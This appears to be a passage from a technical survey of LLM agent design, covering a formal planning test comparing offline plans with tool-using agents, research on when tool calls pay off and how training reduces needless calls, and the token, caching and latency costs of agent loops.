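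An agent can also wrongly decide to stop. Göbel and colleagues' agent gave up on six problems it judged unsolvable, but the direct version solved four of them.

### A planning test with hidden rules

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared planning with acting on 50 tasks where a program could check every action. The researchers wrote the tasks in PDDL, a formal language that defines what each action requires and changes. The models read English descriptions instead of the PDDL. GPT-5 drafted these descriptions from the PDDL files, and the researchers checked them by hand.

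The tasks come from five small worlds, with ten tasks in each. Three are classics of planning research: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms with a two-handed robot, and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The researchers replaced the object names in these with random strings to make memorised solutions less useful. The other two worlds are new and involve assigning traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. Two tasks in each world are impossible, in one case because the destination city has no truck. The shortest solutions to the other 40 take between 2 and 63 actions.

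In one task the checker evaluates, two servers each carry one bucket of traffic and a third bucket is waiting. The goal is to put all three buckets on the first server and switch the second off. The shortest plan removes the second server's bucket, assigns it and the waiting bucket to the first server, and then switches the second server off. Switching the second server off at the start is invalid because it still carries traffic.

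The researchers tested four models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, in two ways. Offline, the model read the whole description and returned a complete plan or the word "unsolvable". They used six prompting strategies:

- direct answering;
- CoT;
- Plan-and-Solve, in which the model lists subgoals before the actions;
- Step-Back, in which it lists the constraints first;
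- Self-Refine, with criticism limited to errors of naming and format;
- Tree of Thoughts, in which it proposes several continuations of a partial plan, scores them and keeps the best two.

Online, the model started with little more than an instruction to solve the task and had to use tools. Seven tools let it inspect the task, the objects, the rules and the current state without changing anything. One tool carried out an action, and another let the model end the episode by declaring the goal reached or impossible. A call with a wrong name or format returned a harmless error, but an action that broke the rules ended the episode in failure.

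The three agent designs were ReAct, Reflexion and Critic. Reflexion agents usually learn between attempts, but here they had only one attempt and wrote themselves a lesson after each badly formed call. In Critic, a second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it. Each model ran once with each design on each task, giving 1,200 offline and 600 online episodes.

### The proof that acting should never be worse

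Before running anything, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that, in this set-up, an agent can always do at least as well as an offline planner. The proof builds such an agent from any offline planner P:

1. The agent makes four inspection calls, for the task overview, the list of objects, the catalogue of actions and the current state. Together these determine the task, and so the description that P would have received.
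2. It runs P on that description internally, without touching the environment, and gets either a plan or the verdict "unsolvable".
3. If the verdict is "unsolvable", the agent submits that. Otherwise it carries out the plan one action at a time and then submits.

These worlds are deterministic, and the agent starts from the same state P planned for. Each action the checker would accept in the offline plan is therefore allowed when the agent performs it, and the final state is the same. If P's plan was wrong, P scored zero, so the agent can't do worse.

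The agent also needs enough calls. A plan of L actions takes L + 5 calls, including four inspections and the final submission. The budget was three times the length of the shortest plan or 20 calls, whichever was larger. A task with a 15-step solution therefore takes 20 calls and has a budget of 45. Every successful offline plan in the study fitted within its budget. If an agent does worse than the same model planning offline, the cause must be how the scaffold presents the task, what the agent chooses to inspect, or when it acts, rather than the environment.

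### What the agents did

All four models did worse as agents. The table gives the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. It omits three strategies, none of which produced the best score for any model.

| Success (%) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Offline* | | | | |
| Direct answering | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| CoT | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
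| Plan-and-Solve | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| *Online* | | | | |
| ReAct | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Reflexion | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Critic | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

GPT-4o had both the best offline result (77.5%, the best of six strategies) and the best online result (40%, the best of three designs). ReAct scored 5 to 17.5 points below direct answering. It scored 10 to 37.5 points below CoT, which is arguably the fairer comparison because a ReAct agent also reasons in writing.

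Most online failures came from invalid actions. The instructions warned that a single invalid action would end the episode, but about two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks ended this way. The agents checked the current state between one action and the next for only 7.3% of actions, and they never checked it in 58% of the episodes in which they acted.

Checking the state rarely is not necessarily a mistake, because when nothing unexpected happens, a careful agent can work out the state from the description and its own actions. In one published episode, GPT-4o solved the server task after checking the state only once, before the first of its four actions. The problem was that the agents tracked the state badly and did not use the tool that would have corrected them.

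The models were also poor at recognising impossible tasks. They correctly declared the task unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and offline planning was little better than acting. Thirteen of the 22 correct offline verdicts came from one task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. Every prompt explained how to declare a task unsolvable, and the models did so wrongly in only one of 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks. Göbel and colleagues' agent, which ran on a newer model, more often declared solvable tasks unsolvable.

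### Was early commitment the cause?

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the most likely cause is overconfident commitment, meaning that the agents acted before they had a complete plan and relied on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked.

Some results fit the explanation that acting too early is the problem. If so, it should do the most damage where one move can get in the way of another, as in block-stacking, and less where a long plan repeats a simple pattern, as in moving balls between rooms. Averaged over all models and designs, success fell from 30.2% offline to 7.3% online on block-stacking, but only from 46.4% to 37.5% on moving balls.

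Differences between the prompts also weaken the explanation. The instructions for all three agent designs included the line "Propose ONE grounded action at a time", while the offline prompts asked for a whole plan. The agents could plan ahead in their thoughts, as GPT-4o did in the server task, but the instructions didn't require it. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore result from following the prompt.

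The agents may also have known less than the offline planners. The proof holds only if the agent fetches the current state at the start, but the instructions recommended only the overview and the action catalogue, and suggested checking the state when unsure. An agent that skipped the check had to rely on the overview's summary of the starting position. Offline planners had the complete starting position in their prompt, which weakens the researchers' argument that rare checking can't explain the deficit because offline planners never check anything.

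Acting seems to have made invalid actions more common, but they also occurred offline, where between 46% and 64% of plans under each strategy contained at least one. Even an agent with no plan could choose only permitted actions, so an invalid action means that the model was wrong about the state or the rules.

Two further experiments would separate these causes. One would give the agent the full offline description at the start. The other would make it write a complete plan before its first action, as the agent in the proof does. The researchers ran neither, so early commitment is still only a reasonable guess.

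### How far the result reaches

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none is a reasoning model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose non-reasoning models because the strategies they tested were designed for such models, and they note that models trained to reason at length may behave differently. A reasoning model may well work out a whole plan before its first action without being told to.

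Each combination of model and design ran once per task. With 40 solvable tasks, an offline strategy had to differ from direct answering by at least 25 points to be significant after the study's statistical correction, and none did. The results therefore don't establish that any of these strategies improves on direct answering. The drop from offline to online is better supported, since it appears for every model and in all five worlds.

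The rule that an invalid action ends the episode also takes away one of the main benefits of acting, which is learning from an error and trying something else. In ALFWorld, an agent that attempts the impossible reads "Nothing happens" and carries on. The researchers defend their rule as a safety requirement, since some real actions can't be undone, and an invalid step also fails an offline plan. They accept that a gentler rule would favour the agents, but it might not help much, because Göbel and colleagues' agent and Su and colleagues' agents could continue after invalid moves and still gained little or lost ground on puzzles of this kind.

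All five worlds are also fully described and deterministic, so acting could not reveal anything the offline planner lacked. But in a household task where the knife could be in any of a dozen drawers, an offline planner can't tell which one from the opening description, while an agent that acts can open them and look.

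## When is a tool call worth making?

Tools can give a model facts, calculations and observations that it lacks, but every call takes time and money, and some results fail to help or even make the answer worse. Whether a call is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of a correct answer and on how much a correct answer is worth.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p₀ without a tool and p₁ with it. V is the value of a correct answer compared with a wrong one, M is the price of the call, and W is the cost of waiting for the result. The call is worth making if

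(p₁ − p₀) × V > M + W

Suppose a correct answer is worth $0.50, a search costs $0.01 and the wait for it costs another $0.02. If the model is right 90% of the time from memory and 96% with search, the search adds 0.06 × $0.50 = $0.03 in expected value, which equals its total cost. If the model is right only 60% of the time from memory and still 96% with search, the search adds 0.36 × $0.50 = $0.18, well above its $0.03 cost.

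A call is worth making only if it improves accuracy by at least its cost divided by V, which is six percentage points here. For an answer worth $5, the threshold is 0.6 points. At the original prices, no call is worth making on questions the model already gets right more than 94% of the time, because accuracy can't rise by another six points.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive the same condition by comparing the expected payoffs of answering from parametric knowledge and calling the tool. In a loop, the rule applies to each new call, and p₀ becomes the chance of being right given what is already in the context. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions rose most with the first search and levelled off after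 about seven, while the number of tokens used per correct response kept rising.

Search can help a lot on some questions even when it barely raises the average score. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models describe people and things mentioned in real chat logs, and scored the facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. If the score is treated as an accuracy, that one-point gain is worth half a cent at the prices above and costs three cents. But a policy that used hindsight to search only where it helped scored 0.94 and searched on 39% of the questions, a gain of about 23 points per search. Some of this gain is luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs and the hindsight policy always takes the better of two. Even so, the result suggests that choosing where to search matters more than whether search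 helps on average.

### Calls that add nothing

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define tool overuse as relying on a tool for a task that the model could have completed without one. Their overuse rate is

O = α × β

where α is the share of all questions the model gets right without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. A model that can solve 80% of the questions alone and calls a tool on half of those has an overuse rate of 40%.

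On the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, the rate was 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.3% for Mistral-7B. Part of the difference comes from α, since Llama solved about 82% of the problems without tools and Mistral about 51%. Llama also made needless calls on a larger share of the problems it could solve without tools, roughly 80% compared with Mistral's 60%. On harder competition problems, the rates were 35.6% for Llama and 12.5% for Mistral. Qian and colleagues also gave 50 easy problems to two complete agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, and told them to use tools only when necessary. None of the problems required a tool, but XAgent used its tools 44 times, 35 of them to handle files. Both systems took about ten times as long as the underlying GPT model alone.

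Zeng and colleagues divide tool overuse into redundant use, where a model calls a tool for something it can do itself, and irrelevant use, where the tool can't help with the task. They tested for irrelevant use by offering models only unsuitable tools. Leading models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases on average, and open models in 62.5%.

To measure redundant tool use, one study ran 16 models on GSM8K eight times without tools and labelled a question simple for a model if the model was right at least half the time. It then gave the models a Python interpreter that they could use or ignore. The six models in the study's frontier group, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, made 0.53 calls per simple question, almost as many as the 0.58 they made per hard one. With the interpreter, their average accuracy rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard questions but fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple ones.

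The calls may not account for all of that fall, and the tool instructions in the prompt may also have contributed. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on simple questions while making only one call per ten questions. The calls alone could explain this loss only if more than 40% of them turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Long tasks contain needless calls too. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 trajectories of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many steps and several kinds of tool. A language-model judge marked 68% of the calls as ones that could be deleted or merged without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. Some of these repeated an earlier call, and others checked a fact that the agent had already confirmed.

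### Calls that agents fail to make

Models also answer from memory when they should have used a tool. Zeng and colleagues estimated how well models could answer each question alone by sampling 1,024 answers without tools. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no tool call on questions where fewer than 20% of these answers were right. Qwen3-8B also averaged 2.2 calls per question where more than 90% of its answers without tools were right.

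In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured both errors on the same questions. They ran each model ten times on each question without tools and counted a tool as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then gave the model a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions and recorded whether the model called it.

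| Share of all questions (%) | Needless calls, arithmetic | Missed calls, arithmetic | Needless calls, facts | Missed calls, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator, but it skipped more necessary searches than it made unnecessary ones. A general instruction to use tools less would therefore have helped it on one task and hurt it on the other. But the definition of necessity is strict, because a model that is right nine times out of ten without the tool still counts as needing it. At the prices in the worked example, a call in that case would only break even, so some of the skipped calls were not worth making.

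Larger models also search too rarely. In Wu and colleagues' test, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 never chose to search and scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when it had to search every time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B searched on 30% of the questions, about half as often as the hindsight policy, and scored 0.72, compared with 0.81 for that policy.

### Why the rule depends on self-assessment

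An agent can't observe either probability in the rule when it decides whether to make a call. The model has to estimate p₀, the chance that its own answer is right, before anyone has checked it. A fixed list of questions that need tools wouldn't replace this estimate, because p₀ depends on the model as well as the question. Estimating p₁ is harder, because p₁ also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use the result.

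The two kinds of misjudgement have different costs. Suppose again that search makes the model right 96% of the time. A model that is right 60% of the time without search but estimates its accuracy at 95% will skip the search and lose 15 cents on average. A model that is right 95% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 60% will spend three cents on a search that adds half a cent of value, losing 2.5 cents on average. If tools never lowered accuracy, a needless call could lose no more than its price, while a missed call could lose up to 45 cents. When calls are cheap and answers are valuable, it is therefore safer to make some needless calls than to miss useful ones.

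But tools sometimes lower accuracy. Forcing GPT-OSS-120B to search worsened 32% of the entity descriptions that it already wrote well from memory. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested agents with deliberately corrupted tool results. In one condition, agents adopted the corrupted search result on 56.4% of the questions they answered correctly without a tool.

Search can also lead a model to answer a question that has no answer, such as who won a World Cup that hasn't taken place. Across nine models, Xie and colleagues found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of unanswerable questions with search, down from 54.7% without it.

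A search may also distort the agent's next estimate. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that search tools make agents overconfident. It suggests this happens because a search nearly always returns something, which an agent can mistake for evidence, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. An overconfident agent sets p₀ too high when it considers another call, and may stop too early.

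### What prompting and reasoning achieved

The simplest remedy is to tell the model when to use its tools. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using When2Tool, a benchmark they built. Its 18 environments cover three reasons for needing a tool: the numbers are too large, the model lacks the fact, or the procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy knowledge task asks for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about an invented entity that can't have appeared in training.

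Researchers ran six open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,250 test tasks that each needed at most one call. With an ordinary prompt, each model made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone. The researchers then tried prompts that discouraged calls, with and without an instruction to reason first about whether a tool was necessary.

| Change from the ordinary prompt, average of six models | Calls per task | Accuracy (points) | Points lost per call saved, easy tasks | Points lost per call saved, hard tasks |
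|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools only if necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 | 3.5 | 44.4 |
| Tools are expensive, use sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| Use sparingly, and reason first | −1.00 | −19.7 | 8.8 | 34.7 |
| Probe&Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Asking models to call tools only when necessary had almost no effect. Describing tools as expensive reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks, but each call avoided on a hard task reduced accuracy far more. Having models reason first slightly reduced the accuracy lost by avoiding calls on easy tasks, but it disrupted tool use in the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

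### Reading the need for a tool from the model's internal state

Probe&Prefill, the last row of the table, is Sun and colleagues' alternative. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The method works in three steps:

1. The researchers made each model answer 900 training tasks without tools. A task counted as needing a tool if the model got it wrong.
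2. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict this label from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.
3. On a new task, the scaffold compares the probe's estimate with a threshold and starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." The model continues from there.

The probes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, including on the Llama models whose tool use had collapsed when they reasoned first. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random task that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

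Steering the models with the probe cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Prompts that lowered accuracy by about as much cut calls by only 4.2%. The opening sentence only partly worked on the Llama models, so the researchers had to force the start of a direct answer or a tool call instead. On an existing benchmark for agents that search while they reason, the method removed up to 56% of search calls without lowering accuracy.

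If a call costs three cents and a correct answer is worth 50 cents, Probe&Prefill saves about 1.4 cents per task in calls and loses 0.9 cents in accuracy, so it comes out slightly ahead. The prompt that describes tools as expensive saves about the same amount but loses 4.2 cents in accuracy. Raising the probe's threshold skips more calls, so a developer can set it to suit the actual prices.

These results bear on why models overuse tools. Zeng and colleagues argue that models misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. Sun and colleagues argue that models have the necessary information but don't act on it. Cheng and colleagues also trained probes, and they traced most of the mismatches to the step between representing the need for a tool and calling it. The direction in the hidden states that marks need was nearly at right angles to the one that marks an upcoming call, so a change along the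 first has little effect on the second. But a probe's success shows only that a classifier can extract the information, and the model may not use it as a judgement about itself. Cheng and colleagues also found a weaker signal on factual questions than on arithmetic, so misjudged knowledge may still explain many of the errors on factual questions.

A general bias towards calling tools may also contribute to unnecessary calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models on requests where the right response was sometimes to ask the user for missing details. When the internal signals for calling and not calling were equally strong, the models still tended to call. Shifting the hidden states to cancel this bias improved five of the six models by 4 to 17 points on requests that needed no call, with little loss on requests that did.

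A probe for need covers only half of the rule, because a call also has to help. When2Tool's tools are simulated and run locally, so a tool that is needed will nearly always help. Wu and colleagues used real web search and a calculator, and trained one classifier to predict need and another to predict whether a call would help. The need classifier usually outperformed the model's self-reports. The benefit classifier added little, probably because the hidden state contains more information about the model than about what a tool will return.

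### Training models to make fewer calls

Reinforcement learning often rewards a tool-using model only for its final answer, with no penalty for tool calls. Under the rule, any gain in accuracy, however small, then justifies another call. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its average number of calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such training can also teach a model to call tools in response to irrelevant features of a prompt. The researchers added a tag resembling a web-index label to factual questions, which the model learned to answer by searching. The trained model then searched on 40.1% of grade-school maths problems that carried the tag and 0.9% of those that didn't. A model can ignore a useless search and still answer correctly, so the reward doesn't reliably discourage such searches. Deducting 0.5 from the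 reward for each call that a separate language model judged unnecessary cut the search rate on tagged problems to 0.2%, and accuracy on them rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

Other methods differ mainly in how they decide that a call was needless. SMART used worked examples instead of rewards. Its training data broke questions into steps and marked whether each step needed a tool, with the reason. Trained models used tools 24% less on average. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.53 calls per question to 0.76 with no loss of accuracy, and its overuse rate fell from 66.2% to 37.8%. On the competition problems its calls also fell by more than half, but its overuse rate only fell from 35.6% to 35.2%. That rate counts questions with at least one needless call, so it doesn't change when a model goes from several needless calls to one.

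Most later methods penalize calls in the reward. Zeng and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and deducted 0.05 per call from correct answers. An extra call therefore has to raise accuracy by at most about 2.5 points to offset its penalty. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32-billion-parameter model's average fell from 2.8 to 1.1, and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

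A reward that weighs tool calls poorly can badly distort training. *ASTRA* (2026) compared three rewards. When the reward counted only the share of sub-tasks solved, the number of calls grew rapidly until training collapsed. When it counted only sub-tasks solved per call, the agent nearly stopped calling tools. Training was stable when the reward balanced the two.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, object that a uniform penalty also discourages calls on questions the model can't solve alone. Their method has the model attempt each training question 16 times, at least twice without tools. It defines the difficulty d as the share of attempts that fail, and multiplies the reward for each attempt by

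d + (1 − d) × ε

where ε is 1 for an attempt with no unnecessary calls and shrinks with every extra one. If all 16 attempts succeed, d is 0 and the penalty applies in full. If only two succeed, d is 0.875 and extra calls can remove at most an eighth of the reward. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, the method cut calls by 18% to 25% on three small models and also improved accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, all of the saving came from questions that need search, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On maths they stayed at about one. *AdaTIR* (2026), which also adjusts its penalty to difficulty, cut calls by 44.4% on one set of competition problems while accuracy rose by 6.6 points.

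Ye and colleagues set a target number of tool calls for each task before training, using a language model's estimate of how many the task needs. The reward compares the agent's calls with that target and deducts for evidence the agent never found. They contrast this with OTC-PO, a 2025 method that compares each attempt with the shortest correct one in the same group, so the target falls as the model makes fewer calls. Their method trains one model to work at low or high effort, which the user selects in the prompt. They report results for Qwen3.5 on GAIA.

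| Training | 9B: success (%) | 9B: calls | 27B: success (%) | 27B: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.2 | 8.26 | 51.3 | 10.66 |
| OTC-PO | 40.6 | 5.01 | 52.1 | 5.57 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 39.8 | 3.42 | 57.4 | 5.20 |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 43.8 | 4.44 | 54.7 | 6.12 |

The table shows the 27-billion-weight OTC-PO model at an earlier point in training, before it fell to 0.01 calls per attempt. In the 9-billion-weight model at low effort, more than half of CARE-PO's saving came from runs that had previously reached the 20-call limit, nearly all of which had ended in a wrong answer.

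The savings did not fully carry over to shorter questions, most of which need only two facts and so leave few calls to remove. On one such benchmark, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. Even on GAIA, the judge rated 21% of the calls removed at low effort as necessary.

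## What does each design cost in tokens, money and time?

The break-even rule for a tool call used a single price, M. In a loop, that price includes more than the search fee because the scaffold resends the result to the model at every later step. The price therefore depends on how many steps follow the call.

### Why the bill grows faster than the number of steps

Suppose a ReAct agent makes n model calls. Every call includes a fixed prompt of P tokens, which holds the instructions, the tool descriptions, any worked examples and the question. Each step adds s tokens to the history, some written by the model and the rest returned by the tool. The first call reads P tokens, the next reads P + s, and the last reads P + (n − 1)s. Added together:

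input tokens = nP + s × n(n − 1)/2

The total number of tokens processed from the fixed prompt grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total from the history grows with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose an agent makes ten calls with a fixed prompt of 3,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,000 tokens (200 written by the model and 800 returned by the tool). The input totals 30,000 + 45,000 = 75,000 tokens, although the longest prompt holds only 12,000. With twenty calls the total is 250,000 tokens, so doubling the number of calls multiplies the input by 3.3. The model processes an 800-token search result nine times if it arrives after the first of ten calls, but only once if it arrives after the ninth.

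The formula also shows when a longer prompt reduces the total number of input tokens. Including 1,000 tokens of worked examples in this run's prompt adds 10,000 input tokens over ten calls. If the examples save the agent one step, the total falls to 72,000, which is lower than the total without them.

### A worked bill

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* lists a small model from March 2026 at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to one task under five designs. All five use the same 3,000-token prompt, which slightly overstates the cost of the designs without tools. The CoT design writes a 1,000-token chain. The plan-then-execute run writes a 600-token plan, makes nine tool calls and passes all the results to a final call that writes 200 tokens. The act-only agent takes the same steps as the ReAct agent but writes 50 tokens per call instead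 of 200.

| Design | Model calls | Tool calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 1 | 0 | 3,000 | 50 | $0.002 | $0.002 |
| CoT | 1 | 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 | $0.007 | $0.007 |
| Plan-then-execute | 2 | 9 | 13,800 | 800 | $0.014 | $0.012 |
| Act-only | 10 | 9 | 68,250 | 500 | $0.053 | $0.015 |
| ReAct | 10 | 9 | 75,000 | 2,000 | $0.065 | $0.023 |

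Without caching, the ReAct run costs almost ten times as much as the CoT call and nearly five times as much as the plan-then-execute run, which makes the same nine tool calls. Most of the difference comes from re-reading the context at each step. Removing the thoughts saves only 18% if the agent still takes ten steps.

### What caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider saves the intermediate results a model computes for each token as it reads a prompt. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those results and charges less for the repeated tokens. GPT-5.4 mini's cached input costs $0.075 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal input price.

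Caching suits a ReAct loop well because each prompt is the previous one with new text added at the end. In the worked run, the model reads 12,000 tokens for the first time and re-reads 63,000. The new tokens cost $0.009, the repeated ones $0.005 and the output $0.009, so caching cuts the total from about $0.065 to $0.023. The plan-then-execute run re-reads only its fixed prompt, so it saves about $0.002. Its cost advantage over ReAct therefore shrinks from nearly fivefold to about twofold.

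*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI built its coding agent around prompt caching. With cache hits, the model's computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Providers still charge something for each re-read token, so the bill grows faster than that. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, a 100-step version of the worked run costs about $4.03 without caching and $0.55 with it, and re-reading accounts for 70% of the cost with caching.

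A cache hit requires an exact match from the first token onward, so a small change near the start of a prompt can undo the saving. Bolin says that changing the model, the available tools or the working directory mid-conversation can cause a cache miss. An early version of Codex lost the cache because it listed some tools in an inconsistent order. The team now reports most changes in a new message at the end of the prompt. Summarising a long history, which agents do to stay within the context window, also breaks the match from the first altered token.

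The cache can expire too. On its recent models, OpenAI keeps an entry for at least 30 minutes by default and charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write it. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, a 100,000-token history costs 4 cents to re-read from the cache and $1 to write again. If an agent waits an hour for a person's approval, its history may have to be written to the cache again, which costs as much as 25 cached reads.

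Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how much prompt caching saved on research agents that searched the web, with a 10,000-token fixed prompt and 40 sessions per setting. Caching cut the cost by about 80% on GPT-5.2 and 78% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 46% to 48% on GPT-4o and 28% to 41% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the gap comes from different discounts. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, cached input cost half the normal price on GPT-4o and a tenth on GPT-5.2.

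Lumer and colleagues also found that caching only the fixed prompt saved about as much as caching the whole history, and they recommend caching only the prompt. That advice probably depends on their unusually long prompt. In the worked run, the history accounts for 36,000 of the 63,000 re-read tokens, and its share rises with every step.

### Prices in late 2026

GPT-5.4 mini is no longer a leading model, so the next table shows what the same token counts would cost at November 2026 rates for OpenAI and for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, including the charge for writing to the cache. Fable's write charge is assumed to be 1.25 times the input price, the ratio on Anthropic's September rate card for Mythos 5.1.

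| Model | Price per million, input / output | CoT | Plan-then-execute | ReAct | ReAct with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0008 | $0.0018 | $0.0085 | $0.0031 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.016 | $0.036 | $0.17 | $0.056 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.064 | $0.142 | $0.68 | $0.225 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.064 | $0.142 | $0.68 | $0.213 |

The designs rank in the same order by cost on each model, with roughly the same ratios between them. The choice of model affects cost much more than the choice of design. Astra costs 80 times as much per token as Luna, and a cached ReAct run on Sol is cheaper than a single CoT call on Astra. In practice, token counts would also differ between models, because some write more and take more steps.

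Cached input, which is text the model has already processed and reads again, has become cheaper relative to other tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%. Cached input now costs a fortieth of the normal input price on Fable 5.2 and a twentieth on the GPT-6.2 models. At these rates, output and new input make up about nine tenths of the ReAct bill with caching.

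Tool fees can then exceed the cost of tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so nine searches cost $0.09 whichever design makes them. On GPT-5.4 mini, this brings the total to about 10 cents for the plan-then-execute run and about 11 cents for the cached ReAct run. A developer who uses a cheap model with paid search saves little by reordering the steps and more by removing a search.

### How long a run takes

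A ReAct agent can't choose its next action until it has seen the last result, so its delays add up. If model call k takes mₖ seconds and the tool call after it takes dₖ, the run takes

T = (m₁ + d₁) + (m₂ + d₂) + … + mₙ

A plan written in advance lets the scaffold start several tool calls together. The time spent on tools is then the length of the longest dependent chain, meaning the slowest sequence of calls in which each needs the result of the one before:

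T = m_plan + (longest dependent chain) + m_answer

Suppose the model takes half a second to start, writes 100 tokens a second, and waits 1.2 seconds for each search. The ReAct run in the worked example takes 25 seconds of model time and 10.8 seconds of searching, or about 36 seconds. The CoT call, which makes no searches, takes 10.5 seconds. The plan-then-execute run takes 19.8 seconds if every search depends on the previous one, 12.6 seconds if the searches form three separate chains of three, and 10.2 seconds, about the same as the CoT call, if all nine are independent.

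Caching reduces cost more than delay. It shortens the time a model takes to read a prompt, but most of the delay comes from writing the response. OpenAI found that caching shortened the wait for the first token by 7% on prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 67% on prompts above 150,000. In Lumer and colleagues' test, the best caching setting for each model shortened that wait by 6% to 31%. Caching the full history on GPT-4o lengthened it by 8.8%, which they attribute to saving tool results.

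Buyers can also pay more for speed or accept delays for a discount. Anthropic sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests that may take up to two hours, and 40% off those that may take up to eight. A CoT call can easily use these discounts. A ten-step loop that sent each call as a separate background request could wait up to 20 hours even with the two-hour limit, and its cache might expire between steps.

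### Measured times and energy

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, KAIST, South Korea, 2025, revised January 2026) reports timings for five designs on hardware the researchers controlled: CoT, ReAct, Reflexion, LATS and LLMCompiler. LATS is a tree search that tries several next steps and keeps exploring the promising ones. LLMCompiler plans its tool calls in advance and runs independent ones in parallel. The researchers tested the designs on HotpotQA questions, WebShop purchases, competition maths and short programs, using Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights, or 70 billion in some tests.

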